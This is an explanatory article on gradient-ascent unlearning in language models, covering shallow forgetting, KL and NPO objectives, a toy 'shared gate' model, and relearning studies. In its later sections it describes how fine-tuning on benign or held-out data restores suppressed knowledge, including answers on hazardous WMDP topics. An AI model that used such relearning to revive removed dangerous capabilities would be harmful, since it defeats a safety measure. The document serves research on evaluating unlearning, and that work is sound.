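# Shallow forgetting in gradient-ascent unlearning, and divergence penalties meant to prevent recovery

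## What is gradient-ascent unlearning, and when is forgetting shallow?

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that some part of its training no longer affects its behavior. A person may ask a company to delete personal data, a publisher may object to a model that recites its books, or a developer may find that a model gives out dangerous instructions. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted material would solve the problem, but it costs far too much for a large model. Gradient-ascent unlearning is one of the simplest substitutes. It reverses the direction of ordinary training updates on the chosen examples, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. But a model can stop producing something and still retain most of what it needs to produce it. Researchers call this shallow forgetting, though they don't all define it the same way.

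### Prediction, loss and the data to forget

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would raise the loss fastest, so ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

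An unlearning method starts with the original model and a forget set, the examples whose influence it should remove. There is usually also a retain set, the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test case in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned language models on this material (fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific dataset). They then used existing methods to try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, they could also fine-tune a model on only the remaining authors to get a retrained reference, a model not trained on the forget set. By this standard, unlearning succeeds when nobody can tell the unlearned model from the reference.

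The retrained reference often classifies some of the forget set correctly. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) chose a hundred images of a single class for image classifiers to forget. Networks that had never seen those images misclassified only about 15% of them in a set of celebrity faces, and 19% in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, because they had learned enough from other images of the same class.

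A forget request can concern behaviour as well as facts. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, study robot policies, models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. Their opening example is a robot that is told to pick the blue cup and grasps the red one with a movement that looks competent. These policies encode actions as tokens, so the same kinds of logits and losses apply. The forget set would hold scenes in which that instruction goes with the unwanted grasp, and the retain set would hold the robot's other tasks. Ranjan and Polyzou add a boundary set of similar cases that unlearning must preserve; an instruction to pick the *red* cup would be an obvious candidate. The forget set marks only the action to remove, so it doesn't indicate the right one.

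### Running training backwards

The method changes one sign. Let θ stand for the weights, ℓ for the loss on a forget example with input x and answer y, and η for the size of the step. Each update is then

θ ← θ + η ∇ℓ(x, y; θ)

where ordinary training would subtract the gradient. The loss goes up and the probability of the recorded answer goes down.

Golatkar and colleagues used gradient ascent in 2019 as a baseline for their own unlearning method, calling it "negative gradient". Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied it to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They were concerned about privacy, since language models can reproduce names, phone numbers and addresses from their training text. They took GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, sampled 200-token passages from a collection of fairly easy-to-extract training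 text, and maximised the summed loss over each passage.

A passage counted as forgotten when two scores both fell below their averages for text the model had never seen. The first measures how much of the passage the model reproduces from prefixes of varying length, and the second measures how often its top prediction is the actual next token. The larger models lost little or no general ability during unlearning and sometimes gained some. Unlearning many passages at once did real damage, though, and unlearning them in chunks worked better. Both scores test the model's outputs without any further training, and most of the later problems come from that omission.

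A year later, in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent more broadly, against harmful answers, copyrighted text and false statements. They no longer aimed to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. They wanted outputs as far as possible from the undesirable ones, and would accept nonsense or blank space in place of a harmful reply. How far one should push a model depends heavily on which of these two goals one has.

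They also found that on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the loss on harmful examples climbed above 60 after roughly 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which point its replies to those prompts had turned into whitespace. The harmful replies probably persisted in part because the loss scores only one recorded answer, and a harmful answer can be written in many other ways.

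In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) rate privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable pieces of data. They are much more doubtful about removing capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, because a model may be able to rebuild them from harmless knowledge. They judge that methods relying on fine-tuning typically mask capabilities and leave the underlying patterns largely untouched.

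### KL divergence and its two opposite uses

Cross-entropy on a recorded answer looks at one token's probability at a time. Many unlearning methods add a term that compares whole distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

The result is zero when the distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

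Take the robot again, with invented numbers and only two possible actions. Before unlearning, the policy gives the red cup a probability of 0.9 and the blue cup 0.1. Afterwards it gives the red cup 0.01 and the blue cup 0.99. Then

KL(original || current) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.82 nats

KL(current || original) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.9) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.1) ≈ 2.22 nats

Both lines compare the same two policies, but the answers differ because the formula weights each outcome by its probability under the distribution that comes first. The drop in the red cup's probability therefore gets a weight of 0.9 when the original policy comes first, and 0.01 when the current policy does. KL(original || current) is the forward KL, and KL(current || original) is the reverse KL.

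Unlearning methods use this quantity for two opposite purposes, and their names don't make clear which. The "KL minimization" baseline in TOFU raises the ordinary loss on the forget set by gradient ascent while minimising the forward KL at every token position of the *retain* set. The KL term keeps the model's predictions about the remaining authors close to what they were, but does not help make the forgetting last. It also did not constrain the model very strongly. After two passes over the forget set, a Llama-2-7B model that Maini and colleagues had treated this way answered a question about one invented author's career by trailing off into repeating the word "running".

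Put the KL divergence on the *forget* set and maximise it, and the purpose changes altogether. Now the term drives the model's predictions on forgotten inputs away from what they used to be, in the hope that the old behaviour will be harder to recover. Ranjan and Polyzou call this a mismatch loss and give avoiding "shallow forgetting" as the reason for it. (The "random mismatch" loss that Yao and colleagues propose is something else: it pairs forget prompts with responses that do not belong to them.)

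A single objective can combine both uses. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) first tried maximising the forward KL on the forget set alone. This also reduced performance on the retained data, so they added terms to minimise the same divergence and the ordinary loss on the retain set. Their method, SCRUB, alternates between an epoch of maximising the divergence on the forget set and an epoch of minimising the retain-set terms. VLA-Forget also has a KL term for each set. The order of the distributions varies between methods. Ranjan and Polyzou maximise the reverse KL on forgotten inputs, while *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), a related method for language models, maximises the forward KL. Readers therefore need to know the dataset, the sign and the order to understand how a method uses KL.

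### What "shallow" can mean

The complaint that matters most in practice is that old behaviour returns after a little more training. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on a small amount of data and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Ideally they measure this on forget examples that were not in that data, since otherwise the model may only be learning the answers afresh. Golatkar and colleagues ran an early version by counting the epochs a network needed to relearn its forgotten images, and the negative-gradient networks relearned them very quickly. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "shallow alignment" for language models whose forgotten knowledge resurfaces in this way.

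Forgetting can also be shallow in the output distribution. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the tokens in one recorded answer, but it may leave much of the model's remaining ranking unchanged, perhaps with a paraphrase as the next most likely answer. *Forgetting Only What Matters* aims to make the model diverge from the original model's behaviour on the forget set, not just to lower confidence in a single target token. A mismatch loss acts directly on this kind of shallowness and can affect other kinds only indirectly, if at all.

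Forgetting can also be checked inside the model, where each layer produces an internal representation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these representations before and after unlearning using centered kernel alignment, a score of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs at a given layer. Most of the methods they tested had mainly changed the final layers and left the intermediate ones largely as they were, which they call shallow forgetting. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. It reports that methods based on gradient ascent weakened the features that mark a person or thing as known, but failed to strengthen those that mark it as unknown, and concludes that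 the model still recognises its targets internally. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), classifies most gradient-based methods as "behavioral suppression" and describes removing knowledge from both outputs and representations as an open challenge.

Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this worry early, in a 2023 call for "deep forgetting". He argued that fine-tuning rewards or penalises a model's outward behaviour, so it tends not to remove the underlying knowledge, and he expected gradient-ascent unlearning to have the same weakness. He wanted unlearned models not to regain the knowledge when fine-tuned on small amounts of data, and not to reveal it to someone who inspects their internals. His argument rested mostly on evidence about fine-tuning in general, not on new tests of unlearning.

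Other papers define deep and shallow forgetting differently. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls unlearning deep when nobody can infer the target fact from the knowledge that remains. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls forgetting superficial if it suppresses only one phrasing of a response, and deep if it also suppresses reasonable paraphrases. In an experiment from that paper on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, four orderings of the training before unlearning led to superficial forgetting and two led to deep forgetting. A model that has forgotten deeply in either sense could still fail a relearning test.

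Quick recovery, familiar outputs and surviving representations often occur together, and surviving representations are a natural explanation for quick recovery. But a network's outputs can change drastically while its representations stay the same. In one simple baseline, Golatkar and colleagues deleted the row of the final layer that produces the score for the forgotten class. Error on that class rose to 100% because the network could no longer predict it, but every earlier layer was unchanged.

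Gradient ascent can change a model's outputs a lot and still unlearn poorly. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tracked the forward KL on the forget set during unlearning and found that gradient ascent drove it to excessive values, while the best results came at moderate ones. By contrast, the retrained reference in Golatkar and colleagues' test has no memory of the hundred held-out images to recover, yet it gives the same answer as the original network on most of them, so a measure of output change could make it look barely unlearned.

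Changing the representations does not guarantee durable forgetting either. RMU, a method that steers a model's hidden representations towards random noise, looked relatively resistant to recovery in tests by Chen and colleagues. But when Yang and colleagues retrained an RMU-treated Llama model on a tenth of the forget set, it again answered more than half of the remaining forget-set questions correctly. A model treated with negative preference optimization, which works on outputs, recovered fewer than a fifth. Ranjan and Polyzou have not yet probed the representations of models treated with their own method, VLA-Forget. They leave this to future work and acknowledge that it would help clarify whether the method removes knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

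## Why can maximising prediction error leave the knowledge in place?

Gradient ascent measures progress by the probability the model assigns to the recorded answers in the forget set. Many changes to the weights can lower that probability. One is to remove whatever produced the answers, but a small change that blocks many answers at once raises the loss just as well and is often much closer to the original weights.

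### One step of ascent

Write z_i for the logit of token i, p_i for its probability and y for the target, the token that gradient ascent is trying to suppress. The loss is

ℓ = −ln p_y = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y

and its slope with respect to each logit is p_i for every token except the target, where it is p_y − 1. In vector form the gradient is p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot target, a list with a 1 in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. If the logits were free to move on their own, a step of ascent of size η would be

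z ← z + η (p − e_y)

The target token's logit falls by η(1 − p_y). Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

This example uses invented numbers but exact arithmetic. Four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the first token is the target, and the step size is 1.

| | Target | Runner-up | Third | Fourth |
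|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Logit change in the first step | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Probability after one step | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Probability after five steps | 0.017 | 0.899 | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| For comparison: target deleted, rest rescaled | 0 | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.033 |

After five steps, the target's probability is close to zero and the runner-up's is close to one. The runner-up has far more than it would if the target were removed and the rest rescaled, while the fourth token has less than it started with. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It shows that a single step in a simplified network where only the last layer learns is guaranteed to lower the target's probability and raise that of the most likely alternative. Among the remaining tokens, likely ones tend to gain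 and unlikely ones tend to lose, but this is not guaranteed. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) gives a short proof of the same ordering for the negative updates used in reinforcement learning. The effect does not require a deep network. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced it in multiclass logistic regression, where it follows from the softmax function alone.

The formula also implies that, among the tokens other than the target, a likelier one always gains more than a less likely one, so their order stays the same and the gaps between them widen. Ascent on one answer therefore most favours the model's second choice, which may be a paraphrase of that answer.

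In a real network, the same weights produce the logits for every input, so changing the logits for one input can change them for others. Suppose that only the last layer learns, and that the earlier layers turn the forget input into a list of features h and another input into features h′. One step on the forget input then changes the other input's logits by η(h·h′)(p − e_y), where the inner product h·h′ measures how far the two lists of features point the same way. Inputs that the network represents similarly are therefore pushed in the same direction. This can usefully spread suppression from a question to its paraphrases, but it can spread it to similar questions that should not be affected. Ascent on other examples can also reorder the alternatives, so the ranking result is exact only for a single example whose logits can move independently.

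Gradient ascent also pushes hardest at the wrong time, as *CE-U* (2025) points out. The force on the target's logit is 1 − p_y, which is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the target and 0.99 when the probability has dropped to 1%. Models tend to be confident about text they have memorised, so ascent starts slowly on that text and speeds up once the target is already unlikely. *CE-U* instead trains the model towards its own predictions with the target removed, as in the last row of the table, so the force is strongest when the model is confident and weakens as the target becomes less likely. It still takes the rest of the distribution from the model's own ranking.

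### An objective with no maximum

The loss on a target, −ln p, grows without limit as the target's probability p approaches zero. Lowering that probability from 70% to 1% adds 4.2 nats. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million adds another 9.2, though hardly anyone sampling from the model would notice the change. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that a model can increase the loss by either lowering the target's logit or raising others until the target's share of the probability collapses. The model can do either without losing any information about the target.

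*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) left plain gradient ascent out of a comparison of fourteen unlearning methods because its objective has no stationary point, that is, no setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. In the paper's run, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, and the general usefulness score fell to 0.000.

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable Forgetting* what must happen inside a network if gradient ascent keeps increasing its prediction error. Their theorem concerns a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers like the feedforward blocks inside a language model.

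1. Let m be the largest gap between any other logit and the target's logit. With C possible classes, m ≤ ℓ ≤ ln(1 + C exp(m)). If the loss goes to infinity, then so does m, and some logit must grow without limit.
2. The logits are the last layer's weights multiplied by the activations, the numbers coming out of the layer before. If the activations stay bounded, the last layer's weights must therefore grow without limit.
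3. If the activations do not stay bounded, the gradient blows up instead. Its size for the last layer is the size of p − e_y times the size of the activations. In ordinary training p − e_y shrinks towards zero as the model learns, but under ascent it does not.

The theorem derives its conclusions from the assumption that the loss or the logits diverge, so it does not prove that they will diverge in a given run. A further theorem extends the growth of gradients to earlier layers under extra conditions, but its printed proof seems to need more than those conditions. One of them is that a measure of how well signals pass back through the layers stays positive at every step, but the measure could still shrink towards zero and cancel the growth. Assuming a fixed positive lower bound on the measure would close that gap.

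The measurements fit the theory, though they come from a different setting. Garg and colleagues unlearned a tenth of the TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model, using gradient difference, which combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set. They trained only LoRA adapters, small added matrices that leave the original weights frozen. Over 1,000 iterations, gradient norms in the feedforward layers reached 100,000. When the researchers passed the adapters through a sine function, whose output cannot exceed 1, the norms stayed between about 10 and 100. The attention layers, which the theorem doesn't cover, were much steadier. Some of the paper's benchmark scores are harder to rely on. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama, a table lists forget quality between 0.42 and 0.48, while the text gives 0.85 to 0.92.

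This growth does not imply that the knowledge has been erased, because in step 2 of the argument, changes to the last layer alone can produce the entire increase in loss. Every earlier layer can stay unchanged, much as when Golatkar and colleagues deleted a single row of the final layer.

### Slowing the collapse with NPO

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the best-known repair. It comes from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it keeps only the rejected ones. If π(y|x) is the probability the current model gives to a whole forget answer, π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability for it, and β is a positive constant, the loss to minimise is the average over the forget set of

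(2/β) ln[1 + (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^β]

This cannot fall below zero, so the objective has a floor. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

The NPO weight equals 1 at the start and falls as the answer becomes less likely than it was. With β = 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets a weight of about 0.02, so training barely lowers its probability any further. With β = 0.1, the same answer still gets 0.77. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. But the weight can still become small at a low β if the answer is long, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token of a twenty-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the whole answer becomes 10^20 times less likely, and even β = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.02.

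*Negative Preference Optimization* proves how much NPO slows the weights' movement in one simple case, binary logistic regression with nearly orthogonal examples and no more forget examples than input dimensions. The distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO's updates shrink exponentially with the distance already covered, so each further unit of distance takes several times as many steps as the one before.

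Experiments on language models partly support this. With a Llama-2-7B chat model and 1% of the TOFU authors to forget, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained reference at its sixth step, then moved sharply away from it. With 5% or 10% to forget, it never got close enough to pass the benchmark's statistical test. NPO levelled off instead of collapsing, and with an added loss on the retain set it was the only method to pass at 10% while keeping most of the model's general ability. NPO's advantage varies between studies. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NPO as a weighted form of gradient ascent that is still unstable. In its TOFU comparison on Llama-2-7B, NPO scored 0.007 for forget quality and plain ascent 0.014. Both failed the test, and neither had lost much general ability. Differences in tuning and stopping time probably explain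 much of the disagreement between the studies.

Huang and colleagues also compared ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on it, while training on the retain set in both cases. At every weighting they tried, ascent moved the model further from the original and reduced its general ability more. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, though, because the model had already learned the forget set, so descent had little left to change.

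On a single example, negative preference optimisation (NPO) updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but scales the update by a weight that shrinks as the example is suppressed. Across many examples, this shifts effort towards those not yet suppressed. The weight does not distinguish between an answer the model can no longer work out and one it has only stopped giving. Because the updates shrink in both cases, unlearning can appear complete even when the model still has the knowledge.

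### How one small change can hide a hundred facts

A toy model makes the difference between hiding and erasing concrete. It is an illustration made for this text and is not evidence about any real network. The model holds a hundred facts. Fact number i has its own strength k_i, and all the facts share one gate g. The logit for answering fact i correctly is

k_i × g − 5

and the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). At the start every k_i is 10 and g is 1, so every logit is 5 and the model gets each fact right with probability 0.993.

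Now run gradient ascent on the average loss over all hundred facts, in small steps. The slope for the gate is 10(1 − p), because every fact pulls on it with a force of k_i(1 − p) and the average keeps that force intact. The slope for a single strength is only g(1 − p)/100, because each strength affects one fact in a hundred. The gate therefore moves at least a thousand times as fast as any strength. By the time g has fallen from 1 to 0, each k_i has dropped from 10 to about 9.9995. Every logit is now −5 and every probability is 0.007. (Ascent would go on to push the gate below zero, since the objective has no maximum. Suppose training stops here.)

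All hundred strengths are still there, even though the model looks as though it has forgotten everything. Suppose we fine-tune it on one fact, with a single ordinary training step of size 0.05. The slope for the gate is now 0.993 × 10, so g jumps from 0 to about 0.50. That raises the logit of every fact to just below zero, so the probabilities of all hundred facts, including the 99 not used in fine-tuning, rise from 0.007 to about 0.49.

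A model whose strengths have actually been erased, with every k_i = 0 and g = 1, also has logits of −5 and produces identical outputs. But the same training step on the same fact has almost no effect. The gate's gradient is zero because the strength it multiplies is zero. The practised fact's strength rises to 0.05, which moves its probability from 0.0067 to 0.0070. The other ninety-nine facts don't change, and they wouldn't however long the fine-tuning on that one fact continued.

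The gated model and the erased model score the same on any measure computed from their outputs on these facts, including cross-entropy loss and a mismatch loss. A relearning test on held-out facts distinguishes them. The toy example also shows why gradient ascent closes the gate instead of erasing the facts. Closing the gate means moving one number by 1, whereas erasing the facts means moving a hundred numbers by 10 each, a straight-line distance of 100 from the starting point. Gradient ascent follows the steepest local slope, which here leads to the nearer solution.

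This result depends on the toy's facts sharing one gate. If each fact had its own, retraining on one fact would reopen only that gate. Evidence suggests that some unlearning in real networks works roughly as if there were a shared gate. Yang and colleagues describe "spurious unlearning neurons" in unlearned language models, which come to suppress the display of the target knowledge during unlearning without removing it. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one model into another during a run. Restoring the activations and the states of the attention components largely brought back the unlearned models' answers about the target knowledge. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had changed how the models retrieve the knowledge.

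However, patching can supply the knowledge it appears to recover. *Representational Inertia* (2026) recovered unlearned knowledge by a similar method, inserting the base model's activations into models treated with several unlearning techniques, and warns that the donor model may have supplied that knowledge. The toy shows how this can happen. Copying the original gate setting into the gated model brings the facts back because the strengths were still there, while copying it into the erased model does not. But copying the products k_i × g makes both models answer correctly, even though the erased model has none of the facts left. Patching results are therefore only suggestive, and the case for retained knowledge is stronger when a little retraining on some facts brings back others.

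The gate also helps explain why reversing the sign of the update does not undo learning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* observes that gradient ascent starts a new trajectory rather than running the original training backwards. Undoing training would mean reversing each step at the weights where it was taken, along with everything that later steps built on it. Ascent instead computes its gradients at the finished model, using only the forget set. If training built up a hundred strengths one by one, ascent need not reduce them the same way.

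### When forget and retain data depend on each other

Gradient ascent can change too little inside the model. It can also change the wrong thing, because what the model learned from the forgotten examples usually overlaps with what it learned from the retained ones. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that this statistical dependence between the two sets is alone enough to keep ascent from reaching the retrained reference model.

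The main experiment used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The researchers took nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images from earlier work. Three were random, and six held images that stood out in an analysis of influence, which estimates how strongly each training image affects predictions on others. The researchers tested gradient ascent with 35 combinations of learning rate and duration, and a version that adds descent on the retain set with 48 combinations. For each combination, they trained 100 networks and compared them with 100 networks retrained without the forget set. Their score, KLoM, is the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of margins. A margin is roughly how strongly a network favours the correct class. A score of zero means a perfect match with retraining.

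Most runs either barely changed the original network or broke it. On the most influential images, no run showed any sign of successful unlearning. On ten random images, some runs of gradient ascent seemed to work, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, and identifying those runs required retrained networks for comparison. The researchers call this "The Ascent Forgets Illusion". On another influential set, some runs with added descent came closer to retraining without breaking the network, but they used around a quarter of the computation of retraining to forget 0.2% of the data. SCRUB, which includes a divergence term on the forget set, stayed close to the original network under the settings the researchers tried.

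If the forget set is chosen at random and the goal is to match a network retrained without it, lowering accuracy on that set is provably the wrong aim. The forgotten images are new to the retrained network and come from the same source as the test images, so its accuracy on both should match. The chance that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of forgotten images. For 500 images and a gap of ten percentage points, that is less than one in ten thousand. If the retrained network gets 90% of test images right, it will almost certainly get more than 80% of the forgotten ones right too, so an unlearned network that fails on all of them behaves very differently. This proof does not count against gradient ascent when the goal is only to stop harmful answers.

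A second set of proofs covers logistic regression, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose that every example, forgotten or retained, has the same loss exp(−w), where w is the model's only weight (this stands in for the usual logistic loss), and add a penalty λw²/2 to keep the weight small. Removing some of the examples leaves the average loss unchanged, so retraining leaves w where it was, at about 1.75 if λ = 0.1. But the combined unlearning objective subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set. These are equal and cancel, leaving only the penalty, which drives w to zero, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability for every input. Every step moves w further from the retrained solution, so stopping early only limits the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the retrained and unlearned solutions lie on opposite sides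 of the original for a range of forget-set sizes, under strict assumptions about which examples overlap. They acknowledge that they have no such proof for multi-layer networks, and that nobody has worked out which kinds of dependence do the most harm.

They also built a four-point example with a two-parameter classifier to test whether later training on the retain set could repair the damage. Some points count several times, for a total weight of 14. The task is to forget two of four identical positive examples. Retraining keeps the old decision boundary, which misclassifies one example. When descent is combined with ascent, the two forgotten examples cancel the two identical ones that should be retained. The optimiser then moves to a different boundary that misclassifies two of the retained examples. That boundary is a local minimum, so ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set can leave the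 model stuck there. The researchers chose the data to produce this failure, so the example shows only that it can happen.

This dependence on shared knowledge probably also encourages hiding knowledge instead of removing it, though these experiments do not test that inference. A retain loss penalises any change that harms performance on the retained examples, so removing knowledge that both sets rely on increases the loss. A change that acts only on inputs resembling the forget set avoids this penalty. A retain loss that better protects the shared knowledge is therefore also likely to preserve more of what the forgotten behaviour depends on.

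## How easily does suppressed behaviour come back?

If gradient ascent mostly hides knowledge, a little ordinary fine-tuning should bring it back, including parts absent from the fine-tuning data, as in the toy model with a shared gate. Several groups have tested this on language models. The behaviour usually returned, but the extent of the recovery depended on how far the unlearning went, the kind of fine-tuning data used and how the model had originally learned the material.

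### Recovery from harmless data

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes benign relearning, in which fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data only loosely related to the forget set brings back the forgotten material. This requires only the ability to fine-tune the unlearned model, without access to the original model or the whole forget set. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model with public weights, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models they host.

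In their clearest test, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors (200 question-and-answer pairs). They chose one book by each author, fine-tuned the unlearned model on forget-set pairs that never mention those books, and checked whether the titles appeared in its answers. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Given the first title and asked to continue the list, the original model produced the second, while the unlearned model produced "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on pairs that mention only *Promise by the Seine*, it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. GPT-4 had made that title up, so the model could hardly have worked it out from the new data and must still have stored it in some form.

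After light unlearning, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover. More fine-tuning didn't always help the attack, and beyond about 40 steps the success rate fell at every level of unlearning.

Fine-tuning on data from outside the forget set also brought back suppressed behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, removed it by gradient ascent, and fine-tuned the model on general facts about three of the characters. The model could then reproduce some of the excerpt word for word. They also tested Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4 graded the answers out of ten, and the original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning through LoRA adapters reduced the average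 to 1.67 with gradient ascent and 1 with NPO. Fine-tuning on general background from public articles raised these averages to 5.2 and 5.08.

The WMDP result is weaker evidence than the one with book titles, because the grade reflects how relevant and useful an answer is and doesn't depend on any single fact. In the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model writes badly garbled text, so part of the gain may come from restored fluency.

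They also built a small experiment to explain the effect. Unlearning can make each token less likely without breaking the association between two parts of a text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the strings until the model never produced that pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on strings that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original strings, it came back on 8% of test prompts after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. It never came back when it had occurred only once. Training on one half of the pair therefore revived the other more easily when the original association was stronger.

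### Recovery or new learning?

The main objection to all relearning tests is that fine-tuning can itself teach the model the answers, so improvement afterwards may not show that any knowledge survived unlearning. Giving the same fine-tuning to a reference model retrained without the forgotten data controls for this. If the unlearned model starts answering correctly and the reference still cannot, the difference comes from knowledge that survived.

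There is usually no such reference for facts learned in pretraining, but held-out facts are an easier substitute. If a model is fine-tuned on data that neither contain nor imply these facts, and it then answers questions about them correctly more often than chance, the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built the most careful version of this test. Their standard for removal is strict. Had the true answer to a question been different, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. If the World Health Organization had started in 1949 and not 1948, for example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero. Nobody can compute that for a language model, so they estimate it:

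1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They ran unlearning on plain sentences and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing only one format. Each fine-tuning run used 628 questions for up to six epochs, and they kept the best result from six learning rates.

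Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on these facts. Deeb and Roger summarise this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but their formula divides the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This is a fairer comparison, since fine-tuning gives both models practice with the question format. Guessing among four options already scores 25%, so a recovery rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of the facts survived. If the original model gets 70% right, an unlearned model with that recovery rate gets 61.6%. It keeps about 81% of the original's margin over guessing, so the facts are still far from removed.

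Stronger unlearning made little difference to recovery. On the historical years, fine-tuning restored most of the forgotten answers even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%. Recovery was also often high without a retain loss, so knowledge can stay hidden in a model even when no retain loss encourages this.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects hidden facts that are certainly still in the model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they ran gradient difference on only the second half, which cut accuracy to 35% but left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Fine-tuning on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

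High recovery is good evidence that the facts were still stored. Low recovery is weaker evidence that they were gone, because the test can miss hidden knowledge if a model suppresses each fact in a separate place.

### The correction about late-taught facts

The fourth dataset in Deeb and Roger's study consists of randomly generated names and birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. In an early version, the forgotten years came back, as the information in the other datasets had. Then a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and it turned out that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After Deeb and Roger fixed this, the recovery rate dropped below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU.

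A recovery rate below 35% means that the model got fewer than 35% of the held-out questions right, since the original model cannot score above 100%. Here Deeb and Roger did have a model that had never learned the facts, and it reached at most 31.2% after fine-tuning on the other birthdays. By this test, gradient difference had removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of the facts.

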